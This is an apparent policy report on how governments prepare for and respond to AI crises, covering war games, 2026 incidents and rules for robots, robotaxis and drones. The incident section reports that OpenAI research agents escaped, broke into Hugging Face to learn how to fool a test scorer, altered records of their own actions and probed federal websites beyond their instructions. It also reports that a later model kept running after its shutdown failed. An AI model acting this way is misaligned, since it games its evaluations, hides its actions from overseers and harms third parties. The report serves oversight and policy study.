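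The US Army ran an exercise with executives from 14 technology companies and with Cyber Command, which runs the US military's cyber operations. In the scenario, set in 2027, a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had become a cyber war. Breaking Defense reported that the adversary used AI to launch repeated attacks that adapted to the Army's defences, arguably too fast for human defenders to keep up with. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, asked afterwards whether people should supervise defensive AI less closely in a conflict than in peacetime. An army with only minutes to decide would have to settle that question beforehand.

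Members of the US House of Representatives have also taken part in a war game, where they considered how to respond to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*).

A human enemy causes the crisis in all three exercises, so, like most cyber plans, they do not cover a model that fails by itself.

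Canada's government has considered loss of control of AI, but in a workshop rather than a simulated crisis. On 26 March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and a think tank brought together about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials. They discussed five possible futures for 2030, from a halt in AI progress to a superintelligent AI that nobody can control. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, concludes that governments should prepare for all five. It recommends some measures that would be worthwhile in any of them, such as monitoring AI incidents and coordinating emergency responses. It also recommends some "necessary bets" that would matter mainly in one future, such as citizen defence brigades in case of a rogue superintelligence. Much of the report adapts a paper that participants received before the workshop,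 so it is weak evidence of what the officials concluded.

### What the players kept asking for

| Exercise | Runs | Invented crisis | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Deadly attack through robots, vehicles and utilities | Players wanted faster attribution and a way to shut down chosen machines |
| European cyber exercises | 3 | Criminals exploit a state-backed model | Officials wanted agreed thresholds and independent testing of models |
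| Viral Uplift | 10 | Pandemic from a virus designed with AI | Players put biological surveillance first |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China and an American company race towards AGI | Players struggled to judge technical claims |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Long race between states and companies | Government teams reacted late, and cooperation often failed |

Some needs depended on the crisis. Players wanted shutdown switches when robots were killing people, and biological surveillance when a virus was spreading. Needs that recur in very different crises are a better guide for a government preparing without knowing which crisis it will face.

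Technical judgement is the clearest example. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted experts who could analyse a hostile AI quickly, and noted that most of them work for companies. The European officials couldn't check what FlowGPT's developer told them, and the Two Moonshots players had the same difficulty with an American company. In a real emergency, developers would also have their own crises to manage. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that the companies were already planning for a public backlash.

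Officials on both sides of the Atlantic also lacked a usable account of which infrastructure was most vulnerable. Governments can start to fix this without waiting for better AI research, because the infrastructure already exists and inspectors can visit it.

Players in every run of Robot Insurgency said that fighting a rogue AI would require international cooperation, including with China, and that a private channel to Beijing would help if governments set it up beforehand. The failed last-minute deals in Intelligence Rising are consistent with this, although most of its players were not diplomats.

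This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent studies would be, because RAND ran four of the five series in much the same format and some researchers worked on more than one. The European scenario also drew on the *International AI Safety Report*, and Stephen Clare helped write both that report and RAND's account of the exercises.

### What the exercises can prove

Designers influence the results when they choose the crisis. In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, for instance, they asked players how to respond when they didn't know who was responsible, and in the scenario the government was already considering shutting down digital systems. This helps explain why attribution and shutdown featured prominently in the findings. The players' reasons are more informative than the topics, particularly their observation that the best responses to China and to a rogue AI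 were incompatible.

None of the crises described above turns out to be a false alarm. An official who disables a city's driverless ambulances because of a mistaken report could also kill people, so a fair set of exercises would include cases where the right decision is to wait. Otherwise players may learn that drastic action is always the safe choice.

The exercises also had no comparison groups. To find out whether a shutdown plan helps, researchers could put 20 groups of officials through the same crisis and give the plan to ten groups chosen at random. Judges who did not know which groups had the plan could then score the decisions. Smith and colleagues propose repeating Robot Insurgency with players who can attribute the attack quickly or who have a response plan to criticise, which would be a step towards such a test. But they changed the scenario slightly between their first four runs,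 so those runs were not exact repetitions.

The needs that players state may differ from what a government actually lacks. A player who asks for secure emergency communications may not know that another agency already has them. Players also don't have to pay for anything, so they have little reason to choose between a backup power system and a hundred more analysts. RAND's notetakers also recorded needs that the discussion only implied, so some of the list depends on interpretation.

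RAND looked for players who worked on AI or national security, or had shown an interest in AI, so they were not typical officials either. Most ministers would probably know less about AI, but in a real crisis they would have more than two hours and could call on lawyers, engineers and their own departments. The exercises could therefore make governments look either better or worse prepared than they are, and it is hard to tell which.

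Funding is another reason for caution. Donors to the RAND centre that produced Robot Insurgency include Open Philanthropy, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. All three have supported work on catastrophic AI risks. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, but they can still affect which dangers researchers study. The Long Term Future Fund, which has similar concerns, initially paid for the research on Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also acknowledge that the three facilitators helped to design the game and write the study. The facilitators had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so they relied partly on memory.

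Despite these weaknesses, the exercises are fairly good evidence about what officials know. If eleven current and former officials doubt that the government can switch off a fleet of hijacked vehicles, either the government has no good procedure or people who might need the procedure have not heard of it. Both problems would cause delay, but they need different remedies, and another discussion is unlikely to show which remedy is needed.

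### What a live test would add

A live test replaces some of the discussion with hands-on work on real equipment. In cybersecurity, teams can practise on a cyber range, a realistic simulated network. Borchers et al. (2026), in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, note that tabletop exercises are much easier to run and suit people in less technical jobs. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes adding advanced AI models to Locked Shields, an international exercise in which teams defend simulated networks against attack. This would show whether defenders can stop an AI-assisted intrusion and how long it takes them.

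A government could test a shutdown in a similar way. Suppose a transport ministry arranges with a taxi company to stop 50 empty driverless cars sometime in a particular month, without telling the staff on duty when. At three o'clock one morning, an official gives the order. Observers record how long it takes to reach someone at the company with the authority to act, how many cars stop, and whether any block a road that ambulances use.

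The test might reveal that the ministry has an old telephone number, or that six cars never receive the command because they are in a garage with no signal. Players in a tabletop exercise are unlikely to discover either fault. The ministry could then correct the faults and repeat the test to measure improvement, which no tabletop exercise allows.

Live tests can cause harm, so it would be sensible to begin on a closed track, with staff ready to stop the test. Each test also covers only a narrow set of conditions. A company that can stop 50 cars that are working normally may still fail to stop 5,000 that an intruder controls, and success in one city is weak evidence that factory robots or drones could be stopped.

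Officials will have to keep using invented crises to prepare for an uncontrolled AI agent, because no responsible government would release one to see whether it could recapture it. But they can run real tests of the parts of the response that don't depend on the cause of the crisis. For example, a water company could disconnect one pumping station from its network for a day to see whether staff can still run it by hand.

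## How governments handled real AI incidents

In a real incident, nobody tells officials when the crisis has begun, and they may not hear of it until it is over. The American government was involved in several AI incidents in 2026, as investigator, adviser, target or user. The known harm ranged from none to the deaths of about 120 children at a school.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Intruders later traced to OpenAI were active in Hugging Face's systems from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. Hugging Face was the first to notice them. Its alarm software, which uses AI to pick out real threats, flagged the intrusion, and its staff locked the intruders out and rebuilt the affected computers. The company later changed its alarms to reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026),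 published on 16 July, described the attacker as an autonomous AI system of unknown origin.

OpenAI was slower to work out what had happened. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 20 July it found evidence that its own agents were the attackers, and it said so publicly the next day. It later admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

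The government therefore heard about the attack from the victim. Hugging Face called the FBI before it learned from OpenAI who was responsible, according to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. An investigator who started work that week could not have known whether the attacker was a criminal gang, a foreign state or a laboratory test gone wrong. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise faced much the same problem. In this case the answer came from OpenAI's logs, nine days after the intrusion began.

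The harm was limited. The intruders reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets. OpenAI found that its models had also got into four accounts on other online services.

Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. A government emergency agency that relied on one company's model might lose hours to the same problem, unless it had arranged special access beforehand or kept its own model ready.

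The first explanation of the agents' motive also needed correcting. OpenAI said in July that they had been after the answers to a test. On 26 August METR and Redwood Research, two research groups OpenAI had asked to investigate, reported that the agents had already found a way to fake the answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. About 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. The two groups also found that some agents had worked on altering the records of their own actions. This matters for government responses because investigators rely on such records to establish what an AI system has done.

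### What officials could do about it

On 23 July a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The break-in had ended ten days earlier. There is no public record of any official ordering OpenAI to act. The company itself shut down and encrypted the research model involved, tightened its controls and paused some of its training.

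The U.S. government had some power over AI companies. In June the Trump administration blocked the release of two Anthropic models on national security grounds, then restored access several weeks later, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls*. But OpenAI never planned to release the research model that led the July attack, so blocking a release could not have prevented the attack.

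State officials had clearer legal authority, at least to act after the event. On 4 August a group of state attorneys general (2026) wrote that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and asked it to preserve its records. Such laws let states punish a company and may make it more careful, but a case is too slow to stop a break-in in progress.

Members of Congress responded mostly by writing letters. On 31 July, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). They were concerned that OpenAI had not detected the attack as it happened, and that safety filters had kept defenders from using AI. On 10 August, 29 members asked OpenAI for its logs. In another letter, 22 members asked Anthropic about three incidents in which its models had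 breached other organisations' systems, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents*. OpenAI replied without releasing the logs, and Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) called the response insufficient.

In September Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by 1 October. He called it "reckless" that the company had not acted more drastically once its researchers knew the agents had gone rogue, according to Axios' *Scoop: OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). A coalition of outside groups had instead asked the administration for an independent inquiry supported by outside auditors, according to MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*.

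Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that endangered lives or the economy. The act would fill a gap in the law, but it probably would not have helped in July, because OpenAI did not know that its agents were the attackers until a week after the attack ended. Until then, the department would have had no reason to send OpenAI the order.

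### A second escape, and agents on federal websites

On 20 September another of OpenAI's research models escaped from a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). This time the company's monitoring raised the alarm within 15 minutes. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, as Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports.

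OpenAI had become much faster at noticing an escape but was still slow to stop one. In July its agents carried out about 17,600 hacking actions in five days. At that rate, they could carry out several hundred more in two and a half hours. A surprise test of the shutdown system, like those a transport ministry could run on driverless cars, might have found the fault earlier.

Late that week, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions during the summer while searching federal websites. Hours later it paused the training of its latest models, its second halt in three months. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, describes two cases. At the Department of Education, agents found keys that software developers use to get government data, but gathered only public information. In the other case, agents took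 public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab that evaluates AI systems, said agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. The department found no evidence that the attempt had affected its website or databases, and the commission said nobody had accessed private information.

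OpenAI warned the agencies, but it is unclear whether either had already noticed the agents. Whether they had noticed matters more for judging preparedness than the harm, which was slight. If an agency learns about AI agents on its website from the company that sent them, it depends on that company to notice them and report them honestly.

### The PHP flaws

The programming language PHP runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites. Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to check it for faults and reported their findings to its developers, who released emergency fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

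Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites, as TechTarget describes in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). The US cyber agency, CISA, issued an order to patch, but its orders bind only civilian federal agencies, so millions of private website owners had to decide for themselves.

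By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The quick fixes may have prevented mass exploitation, the flaws may have been harder to exploit than people feared, or some intrusions may not have been discovered yet. The record does not show how much CISA's order contributed. Its clearest benefit would have been to protect government websites whose managers might otherwise have delayed the fixes.

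CISA could give this order quickly because software flaws found with AI's help are fixed in the familiar way, by installing an update. CISA had the legal authority and a procedure, and it knew who had to comply, but none of this was in place for the escaped agents.

### A request to stop research on codes

In early December, OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, private messages and state secrets. No one had yet reported harm. The National Security Agency then asked both companies to pause this research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

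In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

Early notice gave officials the time they had lacked in July to consider what to do. But the agency reportedly made only a request, and it is not clear that it could have forced the companies to stop. The reassurance about the public also came from the companies, and few outsiders can check it while the findings stay secret.

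A pause might not have been the right response anyway. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). If a rival finds the same weakness, a country that stopped looking will be later to replace its codes. The agency's two jobs, protecting American communications and breaking into foreign ones, can also conflict. It may want to keep a weakness secret when banks need to know about it.

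### The school in Minab

The deadliest incident involved a government's own use of AI. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, a military system supplied by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

Accounts differ on AI's part in the strike. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI (Newsweek, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not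 know what part, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

These accounts can be partly reconciled, because software can work exactly as its makers intended and still pass on an old record that lists a school as a military building. Officers could have made the same mistake with paper files. The speed of the campaign is a better reason to suspect that AI mattered, because 1,000 targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams were presumably working at once, so each had longer than that, but approving targets at such a pace still leaves less time to question each one. Whether that happened at Minab depends on who checked the target, what they saw and how long they took.

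The Pentagon holds that information, but by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began, it had not released the findings of its inquiry, and the public still cannot tell what went wrong. In July, officials could blame their ignorance on a private company that controlled the evidence, but here the Pentagon itself had the authority to use the system, stop using it and investigate it.

### What Washington, London and Brussels changed

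The American government changed little at first. The White House had set itself a deadline of 1 August for a framework on testing AI models before release. It presented the framework to companies early that month, after the Hugging Face break-in had become public, but included no process for public incident reporting, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Officials did not let attendees photograph the framework, so companies were relying on memory to follow it. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in August that the administration had tried to keep its AI executive order from being regulatory, CyberScoop (2026) reported.

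In late September, Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information on the dangers of AI, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The clearest change came in October, when the new federal task force began pressing companies to report problems promptly.

Congress produced proposals but no law. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article summarising New York Times reporting, says that Lieu could not get enough support for the kill-switch bill. A bipartisan safety-testing bill had been waiting since April, and the chairman of the House committee responsible did not expect a vote on AI legislation before 2027.

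The British government changed how it talked about AI. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in September that countries have to "harden and build" their defenses (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*). He was answering a question about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone. He took the warning seriously but said he was more worried about cyberattacks, biochemical risks and models that go beyond their instructions.

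He also called testing "good but clearly insufficient", a notable admission from a government whose main strength in AI safety is testing. He did not back this up with new money or legal powers. He wanted Britain to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek common principles. That will be difficult if the White House holds to its reported position that G20 members should avoid new global rules.

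The European Union had the strongest law, the AI Act, but it was unclear whether it covered the July break-in. The Act largely exempts research and testing that take place before a model's release in Europe. The European Commission's AI safety unit had about 40 people, and the 60-member scientific panel meant to advise on the most capable models had existed only since June. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, discussed AI with senior officials on 4 September. By the end of the month they had not decided whether to propose tougher rules, partly because such rules could hurt Europe's economy if nobody else adopted them.

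### Two readings of the same record

| Incident | Who noticed first | How the US government learned | Official action | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face | The victim called the FBI | Briefings, letters and inquiries | Exposed data and credentials |
| Agents on federal websites | Unclear | OpenAI warned the agencies | Agencies checked for harm | None found |
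| PHP flaws | Security researchers | Not public | CISA's patching order | No mass exploitation reported by 26 October |
| Weaknesses in cryptography | OpenAI and Anthropic | The companies reported them | Reported request to pause | None reported |
| Strike on Minab | Not public | Its own forces were involved | Inquiry with no published findings | About 120 children killed |

Critics of governments can point out that companies, outside researchers and free-software developers did most of the useful work. They found and fixed the PHP flaws and removed the agents from Hugging Face, while officials mostly asked questions afterwards. On this reading, governments were lucky that the first victim of escaped agents was a technology company with its own AI defences. A small hospital might have taken much longer to notice and might have had nobody to rebuild its computers over a weekend.

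The more favourable reading is that the system worked. Hugging Face contained the break-in within days, and website owners had fixes for PHP before any reported wave of attacks. Governments seldom lead the first response to a technical fault, and have no reason to. They need to hear about incidents quickly and be able to take over if the people responding are failing.

By that standard, governments have been too slow to learn of incidents, though they did better in the cryptography case. There is almost no evidence of how well officials can take over, because nobody has needed them to. They might have to step in if several power companies lost control of their systems on the same night.

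Minab is a difficult case for both readings. The military did not have to wait for a company to call or for Congress to give it powers, yet this was by far the deadliest incident. Greater state control over AI would not by itself have made anyone safer there. The Pentagon's findings might show whether an independent check on the targets would have saved the school.

### Missing cases and missing pages

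These are only a few of many incidents. Parekh writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which AI agents did things nobody had asked for. Most were probably trivial. The ones that became famous had an identifiable victim, a company willing to admit what happened or a journalist with good sources, and there is no reason to think they are typical.

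The record covers only incidents that were detected and disclosed, which can make governments look worse than they are. If an agency had quietly warned a power company in time, there would be no incident to report and the public would not know about the warning. Governments can also look better than they are, because undetected failures are missing too. These gaps also distort comparisons between companies. OpenAI has published six further reports of unexpected behaviour by its models, and Anthropic disclosed its three breaches itself, so a developer that looks less for problems and publishes nothing will appear safer than either.

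Secrecy limits what outsiders know about even the well-documented cases. METR and Redwood Research examined only the period from 7 to 13 July, although the behaviour that led to the break-in had begun in May. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) objected that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit, and cited later reporting and research suggesting that the operation was broader than the company had acknowledged. OpenAI also redacted parts of its own report. It may have had good reasons, since a full account of how the agents got out could help someone repeat it, but outsiders cannot tell whether a given redaction protects the public or the company.

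Timing is particularly hard to judge from outside. The public record includes when Hugging Face published its notice and when the White House said that Kratsios knew about the incident, but not when an FBI agent read the first report, whom that agent told or whether anyone considered stepping in. An official log of those decisions, published after a delay with sensitive details removed, would be more useful for measuring preparedness than another account of how the agents escaped.

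## Robots, self-driving vehicles and drones

Officials usually find out about a failure sooner when it involves a moving machine. The intruders at Hugging Face left traces only in computer systems, but a driverless taxi that stops on a bridge blocks traffic, and somebody calls the police. Governments also have more power over moving machines than over AI models. They have spent decades writing safety rules for factories, cars and aircraft, and most robots come under at least one set. As a result, governments are fairly well prepared for a single robot failing, but much less prepared for a fault that affects a whole fleet at once.

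### The rules that robots inherit

Factory robots come under the rules for dangerous machinery. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no standard specifically for robots, so its inspectors enforce general duties, such as fitting guards to moving parts and cutting the power before anyone repairs a machine. The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, covers risk assessment and stopping functions. An update in early 2025 gave clearer guidance on cybersecurity and on robots that work beside people, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026).

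The evidence on whether robots reduce workplace injuries is mixed. The Stanford review cites studies that found far fewer accidents and deaths in areas with many robots, which take over dangerous jobs such as welding. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a review of policy on AI systems that act in the physical world, cites reports that injuries rose after workplaces introduced AI-controlled robots. Both can be true if robots take over some dangerous tasks but also expose workers to new hazards.

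The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate a suspected defect and order the manufacturer to recall every vehicle that has it. Some laws also set out who is responsible when a car drives itself. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company legally liable, usually the manufacturer or fleet operator. German law still treats the human as the driver if the car may ask them to take over, but holds the vehicle's "keeper" liable if the car needs hardly any human input.

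Drones come under aviation law. European rules make a remote pilot responsible for every flight, even when the drone navigates by itself. American rules require drones to broadcast their identity, location and altitude, and British rules require them to be able to land safely if they fail or lose contact.

Most of these rules assume that somebody is responsible for one machine at a time. They work for a robot arm with a faulty guard, but they provide no guidance for a city when 100 cars owned by the same company need rescuing at once.

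### What Cruise left out

The best-known failure of a single robotaxi happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met regulators the next day, but its written report to NHTSA left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had not shown it that part of the video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video at several meetings, but that poor internet connections had interrupted it and nobody had pointed out the dragging.

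The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the accident. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later and recalled 950 vehicles in November. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete reporting and paid another $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

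California already had the power to take Cruise's cars off the road, but no official had similar power over OpenAI's research model in July 2026. The state took three weeks to act, partly because it depended on Cruise for the facts. The delay could have been dangerous, since every other Cruise car ran similar software and might have done the same thing after a similar collision.

### Two fleets with the same average

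Regulators often judge a fleet by its incident rate, which can hide the danger of a shared fault. In a hypothetical example, a city has 1,000 driverless taxis, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking down on any given day. If the cars fail independently, one car stalls every ten days on average, and a tow truck can deal with it.

If the cars in a fleet of 1,000 never fail individually, but a shared fault stops all of them once in 10,000 days, the average is still one stalled car every ten days. A regulator who looked only at that average could not distinguish this fleet from one whose cars fail separately at the same rate, but this fleet would need 1,000 tows in one evening. It might also run without a failure for 20 years first, so a clean record would be weak evidence of safety.

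### San Francisco loses its traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. Robotaxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at darkened junctions and in traffic lanes. Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Fewer cars were probably involved, because one car could stop several times and Waymo ran only hundreds in the city (Fortune, 2025).

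The cars' cautious programming made the problem worse. A car can send a request for help to a person at the company when its software is uncertain about a dark traffic light. During the blackout, the cars sent so many requests that replies slowed down, and so did answers on the hotline for emergency crews. According to the county transportation authority (SFCTA) in its account of a March 2026 hearing, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

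During San Francisco's power outages, Mayor Daniel Lurie sent five text messages in three hours about stranded Waymo cars, including one at 5:46 p.m. about a car blocking a fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. In one case Waymo took almost an hour to respond to the city. Texting is a poor method for a city to rely on, since it works only if the mayor has the right number and someone is free to answer, though it may have been the fastest method available that evening.

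Waymo apologised and said it had trained more hotline staff. It can now alert the whole fleet to a regional power cut, so that cars do not each request remote help at a dark junction. But at the hearing it would not tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars there were for each remote operator. A city needs those figures to estimate how many tow trucks and police officers it would need in the next blackout. At a state hearing in January, the company had said that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in only a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

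Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the failure "entirely foreseeable", Smart Cities Dive reported. Two months before the blackout, the law professor Matthew Wansley had urged officials in a co-written paper to check, before an emergency, whether robotaxi companies could meet their obligations.

The fix for dark traffic lights did not prevent every mass stoppage. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and had to wait for a tow, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*.

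### A hundred taxis stop in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 vehicles were involved (Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026)). Gioino (2026) reported that some stopped on elevated roads, where passengers waited up to two hours. Police said nobody was hurt, although videos appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending stalled taxis.

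The authorities sent traffic police and transport officials to the scene that night, and Baidu suspended the service across the city the next day. In April three national agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to review safety. The government also stopped issuing permits for new driverless vehicles nationwide (The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026). The review ended in late June and some cities began issuing permits again, but neither Baidu nor the government had explained the cause of the outage by late July (The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*, 2026).

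China responded more broadly than California did after the Cruise accident. It stopped Baidu's rivals from expanding while officials checked whether they had the same weakness, which makes sense if other companies could share the fault. But secrecy about the cause limits what anyone outside China can learn from the failure. Officials in London, where Baidu began road tests in July, would want to know whether a lost connection, a faulty update or a hacker stopped the cars, because each needs a different precaution.

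According to an unconfirmed account in 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars lost contact with Baidu's central computers and stopped where they were, as their safety rules required. The article also describes a draft national standard, completed in June, that would require self-driving cars to handle a loss of communications or remote help on their own. That rule would be sensible whatever caused the cars to stop in Wuhan.

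When a self-driving car can't determine how to proceed, stopping is usually the safest response. But if 100 cars stop at once, they can block roads that rescuers need. Regulators therefore have to test the safe stop on whole fleets as well as single cars, and check where the cars would stop.

### Recalls work slowly

Recall law handles faults shared by many vehicles better than the other inherited rules do. When NHTSA finds a defect in a car's software, the manufacturer must correct it in every affected vehicle and can often do so wirelessly. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because some had driven into closed freeway construction zones in San Francisco and Phoenix. According to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), all the recalled vehicles had the fault.

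A recall may not solve the problem, though. In November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, again because some had entered closed freeway lanes. A second recall the same day addressed cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The June correction may have been incomplete, or the cars may have met closures it did not cover.

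Waymo had earlier recalled robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses. It said the corrected software was on all its cars by 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the date Waymo gave (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*). Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. This is fairly good evidence that the agency follows up on software repairs, and that it can take many months to do so.

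These procedures help with a defect that causes an occasional dangerous manoeuvre, but they do little during a mass failure, when a city needs someone who can move the cars.

### Drones over airports

Late on 2 October 2025, Munich Airport stopped flights after people reported drones nearby. Seventeen flights could not take off, 15 arriving flights went to other airports, and the closure affected nearly 3,000 passengers. Ten days earlier, drone sightings had closed Copenhagen's airport for almost four hours.

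Aviation authorities know how to stop aircraft quickly and did so, but they had much less power over the drones. Danish police decided against shooting them down because of the risk to the passengers, aircraft and fuel stores below. Six days after the first Munich closure, the German cabinet approved a bill to let the federal police shoot drones down, which suggests that the existing powers were inadequate or unclear.

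Tests for drone pilots and identity broadcasts help the authorities deal with careless owners, but someone who wants to close an airport can ignore the test and fly a drone that broadcasts nothing. These incidents therefore resemble misuse more than machine failure, and they need not have involved AI. The figures reflect caution as well as danger, because controllers have to act on a sighting before anyone can confirm it.

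### Humanoids and Europe's new machinery law

Existing rules fit humanoid robots less well than they fit cars. The usual way to make an industrial robot safe is to cut its power, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone nearby. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization began work on a separate safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance to stay upright.

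Rules for robots in homes are further behind. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review, which covers developments up to December 2025, found no defined regulations or standard certification for humanoids working unsupervised around vulnerable people in homes or care facilities. Governments have had some time to prepare because humanoids have short battery life and are expensive, with average prices as high as $200,000 in 2024.

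The European Union passed its Machinery Regulation in 2023, and it is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive and covers hazards such as faulty emergency stops and people getting trapped inside machines. It also addresses machines whose behaviour changes as they learn, and requires outside bodies to check some of the riskiest products. Self-driving cars and aerial drones come under other laws.

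One of its rules bars a machine from acting outside "its defined task and movement space". An engineer can easily define both for a welding arm, but this is harder for a household robot meant to do any chore in any room. A definition wide enough to cover every chore and room would hardly restrict the robot.

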